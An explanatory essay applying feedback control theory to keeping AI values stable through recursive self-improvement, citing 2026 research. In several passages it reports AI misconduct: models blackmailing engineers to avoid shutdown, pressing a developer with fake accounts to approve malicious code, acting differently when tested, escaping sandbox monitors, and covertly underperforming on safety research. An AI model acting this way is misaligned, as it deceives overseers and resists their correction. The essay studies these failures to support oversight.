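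Scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, while average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The coding and mathematics answers broke no constraints, but the truthfulness answers had 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues also report that the gain in quality per unit of drift started close to 1 and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle.

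That last result is doubtful. Dividing the average gain by the average drift gives 0.38 for coding and 0.07 for truthfulness, whereas the paper reports 0.67 and 0.60. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but a gap this large needs an explanation. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the cycle limit (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of calibration tasks (six and 18).

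Even if its figures were consistent, the experiment could not show that the safeguards work. The researchers did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift they prevented. The model revised its answers in response to prompts, and its weights never changed. The index measures changes in text, so it can rise when a correct answer replaces a wrong one and may barely change when a falsehood is written in the original style. Finding no violations in 63 coding tasks is also statistically compatible with a violation rate of nearly 5%.

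Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index would miss flaws already present in the first model, and that a system designed to evade detection might succeed. But their experiment shows that software can compare a model with a fixed starting point after every cycle and stop automatically at a limit. That check would be useful in Millidge's loop, but the loop would still need a better measure of values.

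### When the sensor is wrong

The one-number drift model shows what a controller does with a biased measure. As before, each round enlarges the deviation *x* by 20%, and developers apply a correction of 0.7 times the reading. This time the sensor always reads 0.5 too high:

*x*(next) = 1.2 *x* − 0.7(*x* + 0.5) = 0.5 *x* − 0.35

The true deviation settles at −0.7, while the sensor reads −0.2. Suppose a positive deviation means a model is too willing to help with dangerous requests and a negative one means it is too cautious. The sensor makes the model look less cautious than it is, so the developers overcorrect. At −0.7, drift pushes the model a further 0.14 towards caution each round. The correction depends only on the reading of −0.2, so it pushes back by 0.14 and the model stays where it is.

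A controller that also corrects accumulated error, as the integral term of a PID controller does, keeps adjusting until the reading reaches zero. The true deviation then stays at −0.5. The developers see a perfect score, but the model is wrong by exactly the sensor's bias. Tuning the controller can't fix this, because the controller has no information about the bias.

With the opposite bias, a sensor makes a model look safer than it is. A reading that is 0.5 too low leaves the true deviation at +0.7 with the simple controller and +0.5 with the integral term. If the bias grew from round to round, the true deviation would grow with it while the reading stayed close to zero. More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Averaging 100 tests with independent random errors of 1 reduces the random error to 0.1 but leaves a shared bias of 0.5 unchanged. This is a good reason to use varied sensors,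 as Millidge insists.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would produce this flattering kind of bias. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before release. In one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

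A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit used interpretability tools to look for that link, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the drift model's terms, developers have good reason to think that the sensor is biased but do not know the size or sign of the bias.

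This uncertainty already affects how people interpret apparent progress. During an AISI evaluation, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models are aware of being tested. If it is awareness, the evaluation has become a less accurate sensor and the newer models may be no safer.

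Developers can also watch models during ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that finding, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

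One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

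AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

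## Correcting the model in time

Once developers have measured a deviation, they need actuators to reduce it. Millidge names three, all of which already exist: further training, activation steering, and model editing, which changes selected weights to alter or remove a single fact or concept.

Steering takes effect immediately, and developers can switch it off. But it is not part of the weights, so a successor trained from those weights would not inherit it, and developers would have to work out a new correction in each round. The effects of retraining last longer, but it takes far more computation and can damage abilities that developers didn't mean to change.

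### What the actuators must be able to do

In control theory, a system is controllable if its actuators can move it from any state to any other. Good sensors do not guarantee this. Suppose developers can measure both a model's deviation in honesty, *h*, and its deviation in desire for power, *p*, but their only form of training reduces both by the same amount *u*:

*h*(next) = 1.2 *h* − *u*

*p*(next) = 1.2 *p* − *u*

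Subtracting one line from the other gives a gap, *h* − *p*, that grows by 20% each round whatever *u* is. A gap of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 26 rounds, and the developers can't prevent this by changing *u*. They need another actuator that affects the two traits in different proportions. This is why Millidge asks for actuators that together cover all the independent ways values can vary.

He also sets a minimum condition for each actuator. If a dial is labelled "go left", turning it up must move the system left, and turning it up more must move it further left, though the exact distance may vary. If the dial works backwards, feedback increases the deviation. In the drift model, where each round enlarges a deviation *x* by 20%, a correction of 0.7*x* with the wrong sign produces 1.9*x*, so a deviation of 0.01 grows past 1 after eight rounds.

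### The three terms of a PID controller

Given an actuator that meets this condition, developers must decide how hard to push. A PID controller, applied once per round, sets

correction = *K*ₚ × (present deviation) + *K*ᵢ × (sum of deviations so far) + *K*ₔ × (change since the last round)

The three constants are the gains. Using only the proportional term leaves a lasting error if something keeps pushing the system in the same direction. Suppose each round of self-improvement adds 0.1 to the deviation, besides enlarging any deviation that already exists. With a correction of 0.7*x*, the model settles at a deviation of 0.2, where the correction of 0.14 cancels the growth of 0.04 and the push of 0.1. The integral term removes this error, but it can carry the system past the target. The derivative term limits this overshoot by reacting to how fast the deviation is changing.

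Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) have already applied this controller to language models in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. They start from a common steering method, which takes the difference between a network's average activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and pushes the activity in that direction. They show that several popular methods amount to proportional control and therefore leave a lasting error. Their own method adds the integral and derivative terms. In a test on the small language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error under proportional control levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

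The "time" in this controller is the depth of the network. Activity passes through a model's layers in order, and the controller adds up the errors from earlier layers to set the push at later ones. The loop runs inside one model whose weights stay fixed, whereas Millidge's loop runs from one round of self-improvement to the next. The method also computes its errors from prepared prompts, so it does not keep measuring a model's values as they drift. It can serve good or harmful targets, since Nguyen and colleagues used it to make text less toxic and also to make models comply with harmful requests. The method is evidence that control theory can improve an actuator, but nobody has yet shown that such a controller keeps values stable through retraining.

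### Whether alignment training moves a model the right way

Further training is the actuator that developers rely on most, and experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether it meets Millidge's condition.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

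But training on near copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

A different data set, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did better. These situations look quite unlike the test, but the data set matched the best result with 3 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents survived later RL. A correction in Millidge's loop also has to survive further training, because the next round of self-improvement begins as soon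 as the correction is made.

OpenAI had less success with documents. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, a second on as many documents about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through RL on reasoning tasks, without safety training.

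On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and on agentic tasks the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting people's welfare, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more readily during RL.

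That result is close to a case of a correction pushing the model in the wrong direction, though only on one test. The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI used another group's fictional scenarios, while Anthropic used documents describing the character it wanted Claude to have, then followed them with ordinary conversational training. And on OpenAI's blackmail test, the good examples did help more than the bad ones.

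Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", as Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers therefore have actuators that work where tested, but much weaker grounds for trusting them elsewhere. They can limit this problem by keeping some tests out of training and using those tests to judge each correction.

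### Unknown dynamics and sudden jumps

An actuator that pushes in the right direction must also be strong enough to counter whatever self-improvement does next, and nobody knows what that will be. LessWrong readers objected that researchers lack the "physics" of self-improvement, and that an AI's important properties may change suddenly at certain levels of capability. The commenter who warned of sudden changes on *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* added that self-improvement might reinforce itself, because an AI that pursues goals more independently has reason to increase that independence. In the drift model, the growth rate would then rise from round to round.

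Millidge answers that a rough model is enough near the target, so a system that starts in a sensible place can stay there "almost by induction". This is a reasonable reply to the missing physics, but it does not deal with jumps, because the induction needs every round to leave the system close enough to the target to be corrected. If developers in the drift model cannot recover from a deviation above 5, one jump of 6 could not be corrected, even if the controller had worked well for the previous hundred rounds.

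Control theory covers systems that change in steps. O'Reilly's *Topics Beyond This Book*, a chapter from a textbook on feedback, warns that the usual continuous-time theory is safe only when steps are at least five to ten times shorter than the system's fastest changes. For longer steps, engineers have a separate discrete-time theory. But no version of the theory gives a bound on how large an unforeseen jump could be.

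Evidence from reinforcement learning (RL) is mixed on whether models change gradually or suddenly. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one dominant component of the weight changes accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning and evolves linearly during training. The researchers checked this on eight models and could predict late results from early ones. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that learning can proceed in sudden stages in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. The first study measured reasoning in large language models, the second used a toy environment, and neither tracked values through successive rounds of self-improvement. The disagreement extends well beyond Millidge's proposal, and *Continuity Assumptions*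 argues that most reasoning about alignment strategy depends on whether one expects gradual or sudden change.

Some researchers are now trying to supply the missing physics. An early attempt, *Physics of RL*, used a mathematical toy model to study when training produces a model that deliberately seeks reward. In the toy model, more varied training made this more likely, and reward-seeking dominated beyond a certain boundary. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

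For Millidge's purposes, such measurements could replace the invented 20% with an estimate for a particular trait and kind of training. Developers who knew which pressure spreads a bad trait could also change the training before the trait spread. Engineers call this feedforward control, and it doesn't require waiting for a deviation to appear. But the framework describes how traits change during RL, and a round of self-improvement might also bring a new architecture or training method. Measurements made under the old method might not carry over.

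### When the correction comes late

Delay can defeat a controller that has good sensors and good actuators, because a correction based on old readings may push the model in a direction it no longer needs to go. In the drift model, a correction that takes effect *d* rounds late depends on the deviation *d* rounds ago:

*x*(next) = 1.2 *x* − *K* × (*x* from *d* rounds ago)

With a gain *K* of 0.7 and a delay of one round, a deviation overshoots the target somewhat and then dies away. With the same gain and a delay of two rounds, the swings keep growing, and a deviation of 1 reaches about −1.9 by the eighth round and 2.8 by the thirteenth. At the same delay, a gain of 0.4 still brings the deviation under control. It peaks at 1.4, overshoots to about −0.6 and then fades. The range of workable gains narrows quickly as the delay grows.

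| Delay in rounds | Gains that shrink the deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | between 0.2 and 2.2 |
| 1 | between 0.2 and 1.0 |
| 2 | between 0.2 and 0.57 |
| 3 | between 0.2 and 0.37 |
| 4 | between 0.2 and 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

The lower limit is always 0.2 because a weaker correction cannot keep up with the growth. In general, a proportional correction can work only if the delay in rounds is less than 1 divided by the growth rate. At 10% growth the delay must be under ten rounds, and at 50% it must be under two.

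Lowering the gain to allow for delay therefore reduces the growth it can handle. The gain of 0.4 works with two rounds of delay but fails if growth rises above 40%, while a gain of 0.7 without delay works for any growth below 70%. If crossing some capability threshold raised growth to 50%, no proportional gain would work for developers with two rounds of delay.

Millidge notes that a derivative term can offset some delay by correcting for where the deviation is heading. With a proportional gain of 0.22 and a derivative gain of 0.44, the drift model becomes stable even with a delay of five rounds, although a deviation of 1 first grows to about 2.5. But the derivative term depends on the difference between two readings, so it also magnifies random sensor errors.

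### Pausing between rounds

The delays in the table are measured in rounds, and developers can change how long a round lasts. Suppose they need six weeks to find a deviation, retrain the model and check the result. If a round takes three months, they can finish before the next one starts. With three-week rounds the correction comes two rounds late, and with one-week rounds it comes six rounds late, a delay at which no proportional correction works.

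Millidge proposes pausing the AI after each round for as long as testing and correction take. Unlike a falling rocket, an AI can be paused, provided that it accepts the pause or cannot prevent it. Even without a pause, he expects rounds to last weeks or months if each one involves extensive retraining, which would leave time for people to take part directly. If self-improvement came instead through rapid changes to algorithms, developers would have to slow it down or speed up their tests.

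Models that learn after release could make rounds much shorter. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training would then no longer be the last training a model gets. The essay mentions a possible remedy, which is to give the model a small amount of character training every day before it returns to work. This would be a correction loop with a period of one day, and its sensors would have to be equally fast.

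Leading laboratories did pause in late 2026, for different reasons. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The halt system shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but not the time people need to notice a problem, which could be far longer than 35 seconds for a subtle change in values.

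Anthropic's pause was closer to what Millidge had in mind, because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A feedback loop needs this kind of delay between a model's arrival and its use in building the next one. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long it takes to find and correct a deviation, which nobody has measured.

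The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so it does very little to slow AI down. This is partly good news for feedback control, since it suggests that a laboratory can spend six weeks on checks and repairs without losing much progress. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If improvement continues by other routes while training is paused, the system that developers are checking may be out of date by the time they finish.

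### Help from the AI itself

Developers could also shorten the delay by having AI do much of the corrective work. One LessWrong commenter guessed that human oversight and automated alignment research would together make up more than 80% of feedback control in practice. Millidge hopes a well-aligned model will help keep itself aligned.

There is some evidence that models can do this work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to correct ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each kind, it found fixes that raised scores on the target benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive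 RL on other tasks. Since Claude was working to raise particular scores, there is also a risk that the scores improved more than the models' alignment did.

A model that is able to make a correction may still be unwilling to do it well. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Developers who relied on such a model would overestimate how strong their correction was, so someone other than that model has to measure whether the correction worked.
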